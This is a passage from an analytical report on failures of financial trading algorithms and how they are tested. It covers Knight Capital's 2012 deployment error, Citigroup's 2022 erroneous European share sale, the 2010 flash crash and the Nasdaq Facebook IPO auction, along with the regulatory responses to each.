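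The orders also moved prices for other traders. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20 percent of trading during the episode, and the price moved by more than 5 percent. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

### Which test would have found the fault

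The new code worked on all seven servers that had it, so it would have passed even an elaborate test. It could have gone through an exchange's conformance test, a run at twice the usual volume and a session against simulated traders without revealing anything about the eighth server. A program that Knight had retired nine years earlier caused the losses.

A simple test of Power Peg in isolation would have found the fault. A tester could have given it a parent order for 100 shares, reported each purchase back to it, and watched whether it stopped at 100. The SEC pointed out that retesting the old code in 2005 could have revealed that Knight had disabled the counter. Checking the servers a second time in July 2012 could have prevented the incident.

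So this was a deployment failure inside one firm, not an interaction failure. Power Peg's builders intended it to stop, but with its counter out of place it would have kept buying even in a backtest. Other traders presumably increased Knight's loss by moving their prices as Knight bought and sold, but they did not cause the fault.

An error like Knight's could still set off an interaction failure elsewhere. The SEC staff warned in 2014 that one firm's errors can spread quickly across the market and cause a cascade of further errors. The SEC's findings on Knight describe distorted prices but do not mention any other firm's algorithm going wrong in response.

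The case also shows that a certificate can mislead even when the test behind it is good, because the certified program may not be what is running on the servers that other traders deal with. An accurate certificate for Knight's new code would have described the software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. The version numbers in a FIX certificate would have helped only if someone had checked them against the software on all eight.

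### Why the staged installation revealed so little

Knight installed its new software in stages, but this did not help. Staged installation is normally a sensible precaution, because a fault in the new version shows up on one or two machines before it reaches the rest.

The likely reason is timing. The installation began on Friday 27 July, only three trading days before the exchange's scheme opened the following Wednesday, and the orders that would carry the flag did not yet exist. The SEC did not discuss what the stages revealed, so this is an inference, but those days can have shown little more than that the new code did not disrupt the router's ordinary work. The eighth server would also have looked healthy, since nothing had yet activated Power Peg.

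Knight's staged deployment also limited the number of servers with new code, when it should have limited orders and positions, as the European rules on a first deployment do. Once the scheme opened, nothing limited the number of child orders that one parent order could generate. Sending one small flagged order through each of the eight servers on the first morning, and waiting for the result, would probably have exposed the problem with only a few hundred shares traded, but Knight would have needed a working way to stop the eighth server.

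### The controls that Knight lacked

The market access rule already required controls that could have contained the damage. Knight had some in the systems that fed SMARS, its order router, but too few at the point where orders left it. No control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. A price check kept orders within 9.5 percent of the market price, but it did not apply to the 212 parent orders because they arrived before the opening and were intended for the opening auction.

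The missing capital threshold mattered most. Over the 45 minutes, Knight's unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $2.5 million per second. If the $2 million limit on the account had been a hard block, it would probably have stopped the orders within seconds, even if no one knew about Power Peg, the flag or the eighth server.

Knight's case is good evidence for the American preference for placing controls where orders enter the market, but much weaker evidence for the way the rule checks that brokers have built those controls, because Knight had reviewed its own repeatedly.

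### A review of what was already there

Knight's compliance department started its first assessment before the rule took effect. Together with business and technology staff, it concluded that the firm complied. According to the SEC, staff largely listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that the position-monitoring tool could not stop orders.

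A review that works from a list of existing controls can be accurate on every line and still fail to show that one is missing. Knight's first full description of its controls also left out the Electronic Trading Group, a major source of the firm's orders. Another market-making desk was not added until July 2012, although it had been making erroneous trades in the months before. Staff disagreed about whether some of the review procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed.

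An earlier accident had given Knight a reason to examine its trading systems more closely. In October 2011, it ran a weekend disaster recovery exercise with test data. Its market-making desk was still using that data to generate quotes on Monday morning, and the mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. These were reasonable repairs to one system, but Knight did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

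In March 2012, Knight's chief executive was supposed to certify that the firm's controls and procedures complied with the rule, but he signed a statement that Knight had "processes" in place to comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error but treated it as a violation, because a firm can have processes for complying and still not comply. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake.

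Better wording in the certification would probably have changed nothing. The chief executive and the eight employees believed they were certifying compliance, so they would presumably have signed a correctly worded statement too, and it would have been false. Making a senior person sign can encourage that person to ask questions, but the answers come from the underlying reviews, which in this case had never covered the part that failed.

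Nobody outside Knight was required to examine the certificate before the accident either. In October 2013, more than a year after the accident, the SEC (2013) announced a settlement with Knight, the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of its trading loss, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

### How testing entered American practice

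The settlement had a wider effect because the SEC had not yet issued formal guidance on the rule. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale told its clients to check their own systems against the findings. It observed that several findings concerned how a firm installs new code, retests old code and shuts down a malfunctioning system. The rule does not mention these practices. The SEC based those findings on the general duty to maintain "reasonably designed" controls, so American brokers now had reason to test their software even though no provision specifically required it.

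FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, made this more explicit in March 2015. In Regulatory Notice 15-09, *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices*, it told firms that they must have appropriate policies for reviewing and testing any trading algorithm they use. The detailed practices in the notice are suggestions, so firms can largely decide how to do the reviews and tests.

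Many of the suggestions would have helped Knight. FINRA advised firms to have someone other than the developers test the code, keep records of the results, and validate new code more than once before it goes live. It also recommended a separate environment for significant tests, a pilot phase that expands only as results come in, and a way to disable an algorithm in very few steps. FINRA drew the list mainly from its examinations and investigations, which suggests that other firms had these weaknesses too.

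The notice has much less about how algorithms affect one another. It suggests that compliance staff use monitoring tools broad enough to catch activity caused by several algorithms interacting. Its examples are manipulation, wash sales and self-trades, in which two orders from the same firm trade with each other. A firm can look for these among its own algorithms after they go live. For testing before release, the closest suggestion is that firms consider adverse or fast-moving markets where practicable, which a firm could do by replaying a bad day. The notice has no real counterpart to the European requirement that an algorithm must not contribute to disorderly trading.

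### The rule in 2025 and 2026

The rule remains in force. In July 2025, the SEC (2025) asked for comments on renewing the rule's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. In a second notice that September, the SEC (2025) estimated that 500 brokers together spend 80,000 hours a year on the rule, or 160 hours each, plus $20,500 each on hardware and software. At the SEC's hourly rate of about $448, this comes to roughly $46 million a year for the whole industry. Knight lost ten times as much in one morning's trading. The SEC made the estimate for paperwork purposes and may well have left out part of what good controls cost, but the comparison suggests why regulators thought the rule worth having.

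FINRA's examiners still find some of Knight's faults at other firms. *Market Access Rule*, a section of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, describes firms that cannot document their annual review or list the controls they examined. Some firms exempt certain types of order from their price checks, much as Knight exempted orders for the opening auction. Others run several separate control systems and never consider them together.

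FINRA's list of better practices includes checking that hard blocks trigger when an order breaches a limit. FINRA also describes firms that record the market price when an algorithm sends its first child order, then measure how far later child orders move the price from that level. This at least measures an effect on the market, but only once the algorithm is trading.

The SEC itself may enforce its rules less actively than it did. The lawyer Hodgkins argues in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that it now puts fraud ahead of technical violations and that its enforcement has fallen drastically as a result. He writes about enforcement in general, but most breaches of the market access rule would count as technical.

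Exchanges continue to bring cases. In 2026, Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities (USA) $85,000 over controls that were inadequate from November 2021 to April 2026 (FX News Group, *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*). For part of that time, the firm responsible was Cowen, which merged into TD Securities in December 2024.

FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* gives more detail on what is almost certainly the same case, though it does not name the firm. The firm had set one control to act only on orders that reached 500 percent of a stock's average daily volume over the previous 20 days. For a stock that averaged a million shares a day, that meant an order of five million shares. The firm later cut the setting to 30 percent. For stocks priced above $50, another control let through orders up to 5 percent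 away from the market price, although the exchange's guideline for a clearly erroneous trade was 3 percent.

FX News Group reports that neither company had a relevant disciplinary history. But according to FindKnowDo, the predecessor had settled with four other self-regulatory bodies in September 2023 over the same volume control and over failing to supervise overrides of soft blocks. It had told them that it had fixed or was fixing these problems, but it had not, and there was no procedure for reviewing overrides until July 2025.

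## Citigroup's mistaken sale of 2 May 2022

Lax limits and unsupervised overrides of soft blocks had already contributed to a far larger accident in London. On the morning of 2 May 2022, more than four years after RTS 6 came into force, a trader at Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. The trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later, after Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and prices across Europe had briefly plunged.

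The fullest accounts are the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large banks and investment firms. All times are London time.

### A number in the wrong box

A client had asked Citigroup to sell futures on an index of shares from around the world. The trade exposed the bank to falling prices, so a trader tried to offset part of the risk by selling the European shares in the index. A spreadsheet tool for working out baskets of shares was unavailable, and the trader entered the order directly in the desk's order management system. The screen had one box for the basket's dollar value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, and each unit was worth $7,684.40.

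The trader checked the total before continuing. However, the field that should have multiplied the units by the index price had lost its data feed and used a price of −1 instead. It displayed −58,000,000, which could easily be read as a $58 million sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56 the system displayed a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks and most from soft blocks, all in one list. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. The warning at the bottom of the list came from a $100 million soft block on the basket's total value. It should have been the most useful warning, but it too depended on missing market data, so it showed only that the system could not find the value.

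A final window then showed what was left after the hard blocks: 291 orders worth about $196 billion. The trader clicked OK.

Traders on this desk had grown used to dismissing pop-ups. In November 2020, one of them closed a price-limit warning that turned out to matter, and explained that such warnings often appeared because of problems with market data. Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that managers in the share-trading business did not monitor overrides of soft blocks, including those in this order system. The auditors warned that a mistaken order could disrupt the market.

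### From $444 billion to $1.4 billion

The FCA traced the basket through Citigroup's systems:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order management system stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system rejected on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| The algorithm began to execute | 284 | $189 billion |
| Controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
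| No control suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup used a common type of algorithm called VWAP (volume-weighted average price), which spreads an order over the day according to how much of each share usually trades at each time. It worked as Citigroup expected, and its slowness limited the damage. Citigroup sold about 0.3 percent of the mistaken basket, but that was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

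Most of the suspensions during trading came from a limit on how fast the system could send messages, regardless of what the orders were worth.

The main gap was that the London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident. The FCA concluded that the same kind of block in London would have cancelled every order.

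London had a hard block on any order worth more than $2 billion. But orders in the mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion, so a typical order passed. The average order in the basket the trader intended would have been about $166,000, roughly one twelve-thousandth of the limit.

Another hard block stopped orders larger than 95 percent of a share's average daily trading volume, but only if they bypassed the algorithms. Orders sent to an algorithm faced a soft block at 30 percent, which the trader overrode. According to the FCA, the 95 percent limit would also have stopped the entire basket had it applied. This implies that Citigroup had set its algorithm to sell more than 95 percent of an average day's volume in every share in the basket.

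One control suspended an order during trading if the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it for the next two years. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the old threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

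### The people watching

The team that monitored the bank's own algorithmic orders was short of staff, and one post had been empty for a year. At 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up appeared, the team handed over monitoring because of planned leave to a desk that normally looked after clients' orders.

As the basket reached the algorithm, the monitoring screen showed 284 alerts in six seconds, each for an order above $25 million. The covering desk did not escalate the alerts or the suspensions that followed. It was busy with clients asking about the falling market, and it called other trading desks and read the newswires to find the cause.

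A separate team watched for disorderly trading, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07, after seeing an unexpected and fast-growing short position in the bank's risk system. Cancelling the order took several attempts.

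### How the market responded

An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Nasdaq, which runs the exchanges in Stockholm, Helsinki and Copenhagen, measured larger drops of about 8 percent in Sweden, 7 percent in Finland and 6.5 percent in Denmark, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. Mellor (2022), in *One Citi trader’s bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash*, reported falls of around 3 percent in the main Dutch index and over 5 percent in the Belgian one. Eight individual shares moved far enough to trigger Citigroup's 15 percent threshold.

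Nasdaq identified Citigroup as the largest seller, and its disciplinary committee in Helsinki concluded that the bank had triggered the fall. The British regulators wrote more cautiously that the sale coincided with the fall. None of these findings breaks down the rest of the trading, so they don't show how much other firms' algorithms sold or whether market makers withdrew their quotes.

In Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*, John Plassard of the Swiss firm Mirabaud blamed the algorithms and "stops" that the mistake had triggered. Stops are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. His explanation is plausible, but it is conjecture.

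The timing of the recovery offers a little indirect evidence. Cyprus Mail's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday-thinned trading* (2022) puts the start of the move at around 08:58. The Nordic drop lasted about seven minutes, so prices there had largely recovered by about 09:05. Yet at 09:07 the trader saw Citigroup's short position still growing rapidly. If those times are right, Nordic prices recovered while the bank was still selling somewhere in Europe. Other traders may have sold or stood aside for a few minutes and then come back. Alternatively, suspensions may have already stopped most of Citigroup's sales of Nordic shares, with no cascade among other firms' algorithms.

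No one has established why the Nordic markets fell so far. A public holiday in London reduced trading volumes that day. The algorithm planned its sales from historical volumes, so unless someone had adjusted it for the holiday, it would have sold too fast for the number of buyers present. But both explanations apply as much to Amsterdam as to Stockholm. The mistaken orders may have been larger relative to normal trading in Nordic shares, but the regulators did not publish a breakdown of the basket by country. A technical fault at the exchange seems unlikely, because investingLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash* (2022) reports that Nasdaq found no disturbance in its systems.

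It is also unclear whether trading halts operated. The British regulators' accounts of the morning and the Helsinki decision mention none. A month later, ESMA's chair, Verena Ross, called the crash another example of the central role of halts and said their design might need discussion (Euronews, 2022). Her remarks are consistent with halts having either helped or failed to trigger. The crash was one of the events that led ESMA to publish guidance on halts, according to PwC Plus' *ESMA puts forward expectations towards effective circuit breaker implementation*.

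### Would a test for disorder have prevented it?

Nick Idelson of TraderServe told A-Team Insight that effective testing for market disorder, which his company sells, could have "entirely prevented" the crash.

Citigroup's testing was poor. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the bank tested its controls one system at a time. Nobody had followed a test order from entry to execution, or checked what the later systems did after a trader overrode a soft block. In 2021, Citigroup's testing teams could not show internal auditors that they had tested trading controls adequately.

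An earlier accident at Citigroup involved two of its systems. In January 2021 the bank switched off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A bug also switched off others, including one against duplicate orders. Four months later, the router generated more than a million orders for one company's shares in half an hour, and the exchange noticed before Citigroup did.

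But before May 2022, Citigroup most needed to test its own system in isolation. A tester could have entered 58 million units, clicked through every warning and counted the orders that reached a dummy exchange. The test would have sent $189 billion of orders to the algorithm, making it obvious that the system needed a hard block on the whole basket.

The regulators blamed Citigroup's limits, alerts, monitoring and testing but did not fault the algorithm's logic, so an interaction test with an ordinary order would probably have revealed no problem. Testing an absurdly large order could have been useful. Testers could have started with a $58 million basket in a simulated market, repeatedly multiplied it by ten, and looked for the size at which the sale caused disorder. They could also have checked whether the 15 percent threshold suspended the orders before or after that point, and whether artificial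 traders with stop orders deepened the fall.

Such results would help a firm decide where to set its limits. After the accident, Citigroup gave London a $4 billion basket limit, nearly three times what it had sold on 2 May. That limit may be reasonable for an algorithm that spreads its sales over a day, but testing the algorithm in isolation cannot show whether it is. A simulated market would give only a rough answer, because its artificial traders would be reacting to a sale far outside the data used to build them.

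Idelson's claim also assumes that Citigroup would have acted on a bad result. The bank already had a hard block in New York that it could have copied, and the Prudential Regulation Authority had criticised its controls in 2019, 2020 and 2021. It had fixed most of the problems its auditors and compliance staff identified, but still had no basket limit in London. After the accident, Citigroup took only 11 days to add the two missing hard blocks, cut the limit on each order to $250 million and return the price threshold to 5 percent.

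Better testing might well have prevented the crash, mainly by exposing a missing limit. Finding a missing limit is simpler than testing how algorithms interact.

### The fines and ESMA's inquiry

Citigroup lost $48 million on the mistaken sale. In May 2024, the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised on the case. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined a European subsidiary almost €13 million in the same month (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The trading loss and the three fines total more than £100 million.

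Nasdaq's disciplinary committees imposed smaller fines of 6 million Swedish kronor in Stockholm and €350,000 in Helsinki. The Helsinki case also covered the exchange's difficulty reaching the bank. The person registered as Citigroup's head of trading no longer held that job, and Nasdaq had to make several calls to find someone who could explain the sale. It got an explanation at 10:09, about an hour after the trader cancelled the order.

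ESMA and the national regulators first sent questionnaires about pre-trade controls to a sample of EU firms. In January 2024, ESMA (2024) announced a common supervisory action, a coordinated inquiry with national regulators, to gather more detail. The results came out in July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025), and were used in the 2026 briefing on hard and soft blocks. The inquiry's stated aims concerned only firms' pre-trade controls, not how other algorithms had responded to Citigroup's sale.

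## Failures between systems: the crash of 6 May 2010 and Nasdaq's Facebook auction

Researchers know much more about how other algorithms responded in an American crash twelve years earlier. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report that autumn. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted most of the report's summary, the source for the sequence of events below. All times are New York time.

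In the crash of 6 May 2010, a fund company wanted to sell, and its algorithm sold in the way the company had chosen. Nobody at the centre of the crash had typed a wrong number or forgotten to update a server.

### A sale tied to trading volume

The fall started in Chicago, in the market for a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and buyers were withdrawing. Waiting orders to buy E-minis shrank from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

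At 2:32 a fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shares against a further fall. Its algorithm was programmed to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Its pace therefore depended on what other traders were doing at the time, while the pace of Citigroup's algorithm in 2022 was based on historical volumes.

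The company had sold at least as many contracts in one day during the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with several algorithms that took price, time and volume into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

### How the selling fed on itself

The joint report describes a loop, which ran roughly as follows:

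1. The algorithm sold contracts, and high-frequency traders bought many of the first ones. These are firms whose programs trade very often but hold little. Together they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts.
2. These firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts between them. From 2:41 to 2:44 they sold about 2,000, and so competed with the algorithm for the same buyers.
3. There were too few buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, so the fast traders bought and resold them among themselves. Trading volume rose.
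4. The algorithm measured the higher volume and sold faster.
5. The extra contracts reached the same fast traders, who had to pass them on as well.

In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. Under the 9 percent rule, those trades alone would have justified selling about 2,400 contracts in the next minute. The price fell 1.7 percent in about the same period, and waiting buy orders shrank to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, which ended the fall in futures prices.

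A simplified model shows why the 9 percent setting could be harmless on one day and dangerous on another. Suppose other business produces *B* contracts of volume a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells adds *k* contracts of volume, counting the sale itself and every resale. Volume in each minute is then *B* plus 0.09*k* times the previous minute's volume. If every contract goes straight to someone who keeps it, *k* is 1 and volume settles about 10 percent above *B*. If *k* is 5, volume settles at 1.8 times *B*. If *k* is above about 11, volume keeps growing until the order is complete or something else stops it.

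The booksellers' prices also depended on the product of two multipliers. In the crash, the seller chose the 9 percent, while everyone else's behaviour determined *k*, which rises when long-term buyers leave. The model leaves out price, but the fast fall in price made matters worse on the day by giving buyers another reason to wait.

### From futures to shares

Arbitrageurs, who profit when the same thing has different prices in two markets, spread the fall from Chicago to the share market. They bought E-minis as they became cheap and sold the shares in the index, or shares in SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks it. SPY lost more than 6 percent in four and a half minutes.

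In the share market, many firms that normally quoted prices then stopped trading, because they had set their programs to pause after a sharp move. Staff had to decide whether to restart the programs. They wondered whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave the firms with unwanted positions, and whether something terrible had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms resumed with less attractive quotes or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew. Brokers that usually filled small investors' orders from their own holdings sent most of those orders to the exchanges, where buyers were already scarce.

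Some sell orders could be filled only at stub quotes, absurd prices that market makers posted just to satisfy a duty to quote at all times. Accenture, for example, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 a minute later (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). Futures had been recovering since 2:45. According to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, some shares kept falling after the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in them, as orders went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because the prices were at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

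Programming an algorithm to pause after a sharp price move is a sensible precaution, and a firm can test it thoroughly by feeding the algorithm falling prices. Each pause probably worked as designed on 6 May. One firm's withdrawal might have made little difference, but many firms had chosen similar precautions, and their combined withdrawal removed the buyers each had counted on.

### Programs that behaved as usual

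In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every E-mini trade in the main sessions from 3 to 6 May 2010, which involved more than 15,000 accounts. They used the first three days to identify 16 high-frequency accounts and a larger group of slower market makers. They then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price, and checked whether the pattern changed on the day of the crash.

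The high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change significantly while prices fell, but that of the slower market makers did. The high-frequency traders' combined holding never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers held at most 1,500. Together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what Waddell & Reed was selling.

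The fast traders' usual behaviour already put slower participants at a disadvantage. On the three ordinary days, they made 34 percent of all purchases that filled a waiting sell order, but their share rose to 58 percent among the last 100 contracts sold before the price moved up. They bought just before prices rose and sold just before prices fell, and they did much the same on 6 May.

The study covers only completed trades, so it could have missed a change in the orders these firms placed and cancelled. Even so, it is the best evidence that this was an interaction failure. Someone who had watched the 16 accounts on 5 May could have roughly predicted how they would trade the next day, but would have had no reason to expect a crash.

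### Was the large sale to blame?

In a response reproduced by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME Group objected to the emphasis on one seller. It called the sale a legitimate hedge and pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume during the sale.

The second figure is weak evidence because the company had set its algorithm to sell at about 9 percent of volume, however high volume went. Volume also includes every trade the fast traders made with each other. The joint report's figures for net sales are more useful. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought. Investors who were increasing theirs bought only about 50,000 more than they sold, which left a gap of about 30,000. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in that time, so if everyone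 else had traded as they did, there would have been no gap without it.

The selling after the pause supports CME Group's case, though. At 2:45 the algorithm still had 40,000 contracts to sell, and it sold them by about 2:51 while prices were rising. It sold about 7,000 contracts a minute, compared with fewer than 3,000 a minute before the pause. Prices recovered despite the faster selling because buyers had returned, so a large sale, however fast, can't have been enough by itself to cause the crash.

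Researchers disagree about how much the speed of the sale mattered. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) found that the price fell further than the size of the sale would predict, and suggested that rapid selling deepens temporary falls. The data firm Nanex argued that the seller never sent orders that would trade immediately. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had data from Waddell & Reed, found that about half of the seller's orders were market orders, according to Kirilenko and colleagues.

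#### The spoofer

In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) accused another trader of contributing to the crash. Navinder Singh Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in London and used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel. This is called spoofing, and it is meant to make other traders think many people want to sell. The program kept his orders at least three or four price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the price came closer.

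Sarao admitted the allegations in 2016. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) states that on 6 May the program ran for more than four hours, changed its orders over 81,000 times and traded only 81 contracts. Its orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all waiting sell orders until he cancelled them at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020.

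Aldrich and colleagues doubt that he caused the crash. Over 34 trading days, they measured how the price moved in the five seconds after a change in the orders waiting at the price levels he typically used. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale, about the size of his usual set of orders, was associated with a fall of 0.0135 basis points. The price fell about 500 basis points in the crash, about 37,000 times as much. The measured effect was statistically significant only if the sample included 6 May.

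An average over mostly ordinary days may understate the effect of such orders when traders are frightened. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some algorithms could have been reading those levels of the order book, and that the imbalance could have led other traders to leave. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book, but that doesn't establish that the crash would not have happened without him.

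#### The broken link between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) propose in *The flash crash* that trading between markets broke down. Normally a large seller in Chicago reaches buyers elsewhere, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and quickly sell something equivalent in another market. If they stop, the seller can rely only on local buyers. As evidence, Menkveld (2017) reports in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that prices of the same asset on different venues drifted unusually far apart seconds before they plunged. The shares whose prices separated first were the first to crash, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

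They call their evidence suggestive. They say the link between futures and SPY broke at about 2:44:27, when futures had already been falling steeply for two or three minutes. The break could explain why the last minute was so bad, but hardly how the fall began.

Aldrich and colleagues found that, until the pause, the order book for SPY on Nasdaq's exchange still reacted to price changes in Chicago within 7 to 8 milliseconds, so signals were getting through even after the prices had separated. After the pause, that reaction disappeared until about 2:55. They suspect that arbitrageurs had bought so many futures and sold so many shares that they had reached their own risk limits. If they are right, the limits that protected each firm also cut the connection that the wider market needed.

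They also found that reports of SPY trades reached the market later and later as the crash went on, and that the recovery began soon after the delay hit 90 seconds. They treat this as preliminary. The SEC and CFTC staffs did not believe data delays were the main cause.

### Testing the seller's algorithm

None of the European testing rules existed in 2010, but the selling algorithm would probably have passed the tests they require. It communicated correctly with the exchange. If a tester had doubled the trading volume, as Article 10 of RTS 6 requires, the algorithm would have sold twice as fast, and it would have passed as long as its systems kept up.

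A backtest on a recording of a price collapse would have shown the algorithm selling all the way down, and a tester could have asked for a price limit. But Waddell & Reed already knew the algorithm would do this when it chose the setting, and the backtest would have given it no strong reason to change its mind. Recorded volume does not rise when the algorithm sells, so *k* is effectively zero in a backtest and the loop cannot appear.

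A small live trial would have missed this failure too, because the fast traders could have bought 75 contracts and passed them on without anyone noticing. *Dynamic Coupling and Market Instability* (2020), a study of feedback between high-frequency traders, warns that the harm from a loop may become apparent only once the loop is strong enough. Low limits make a trial safe by keeping the loop weak, so the trial can't show what a stronger loop would do.

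The remaining option is a simulated market, and research on the crash gives a fairly good idea of what the simulation would have needed. The order had to be the full 75,000 contracts, because intermediaries might have been able to hold a twentieth of that. The order book had to be as thin as it was at 2:30 that afternoon, which was thinner than on an average day. The artificial traders had to include fast traders who would not hold more than about 4,000 contracts, slower market makers who changed their behaviour under pressure, long-term buyers who might wait, and perhaps a spoofer. Reproducing the fall in shares would also have required a second market, arbitrageurs with risk limits, and quoting programs that paused themselves.

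The real population was much larger. CME Group counted more than 250 firms and 8,300 accounts trading E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m. A tester wouldn't have needed to copy them all, since 16 accounts did about a third of the trading and were consistent from day to day. But the seller could not have identified those 16, because E-mini traders are anonymous to each other. Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential records that the exchange had given to the CFTC. Only the exchange or its regulator could have built realistic opponents.

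They could also have checked the order without a simulation. On the evening of 5 May, the records showed that the intermediaries together would hold about 6,000 contracts at most. Comparing that number with the order to sell 75,000 would have shown that the sale depended on other buyers arriving in time, which is a good reason not to let an algorithm ignore the price. The comparison would not have predicted a crash, since larger sales had gone through safely.

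### The Facebook auction

Facebook's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 18 May 2012. For a new share, the exchange collects orders and then holds an opening auction, which it calls the cross. A program calculates the price at which the most shares can change hands and trades them all at that price. Nasdaq planned to run Facebook's cross at 11:05 a.m.

Traders could still cancel orders while Nasdaq's program calculated the price, so Nasdaq had added a validation check. After each calculation, the program compared the orders it had used with those in the matching engine, and recalculated if any had been cancelled. According to the SEC's order against Nasdaq, as quoted by Courthouse News, cancellations that arrived during the second calculation would force a third, and so on. That morning cancellations kept arriving, and the program could not finish.

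Nasdaq had tested the Facebook auction in the preceding weeks with up to 40,000 orders, but on the day it received more than 496,000. The Register (2013) reports that the tests used ZWZZT, a dummy security on which brokers could practise, and quotes Eric Hunsader, the founder of Nanex, who blamed the trouble on "inadequate testing".

Twelve times as many orders can make this kind of loop far more than twelve times as likely. Suppose cancellations arrive at random and, in a test, an average of 0.5 arrive during each calculation. The chance that none arrives is *e*^(−0.5), or 61 percent, so the program usually finishes at the first or second attempt. With 12.4 times as many cancellations, the average is 6.2 and the chance that none arrives is *e*^(−6.2), or about one in 490. If more orders also slow each calculation, the chance is even lower. These rates are invented, but they show how a test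 could go smoothly and give almost no warning.

Doubling the tested volume, by analogy with the European rule for firms, would have meant only 80,000 orders, less than a sixth of the real number. A bigger test could also have missed the loop if it included few cancellations.

### Thirty-eight thousand missing orders

Nasdaq's staff did not know why the cross was stuck. After trying to fix it, they switched to a backup, and the auction ran at 11:30. The program was by then 19 minutes behind, so it set the price from the orders and cancellations it had received up to 11:11 and left out more than 38,000 orders that should have taken part, according to the SEC. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines NASDAQ for Violations Surrounding Facebook IPO*, a status check would have revealed the delay, but nobody ran one.

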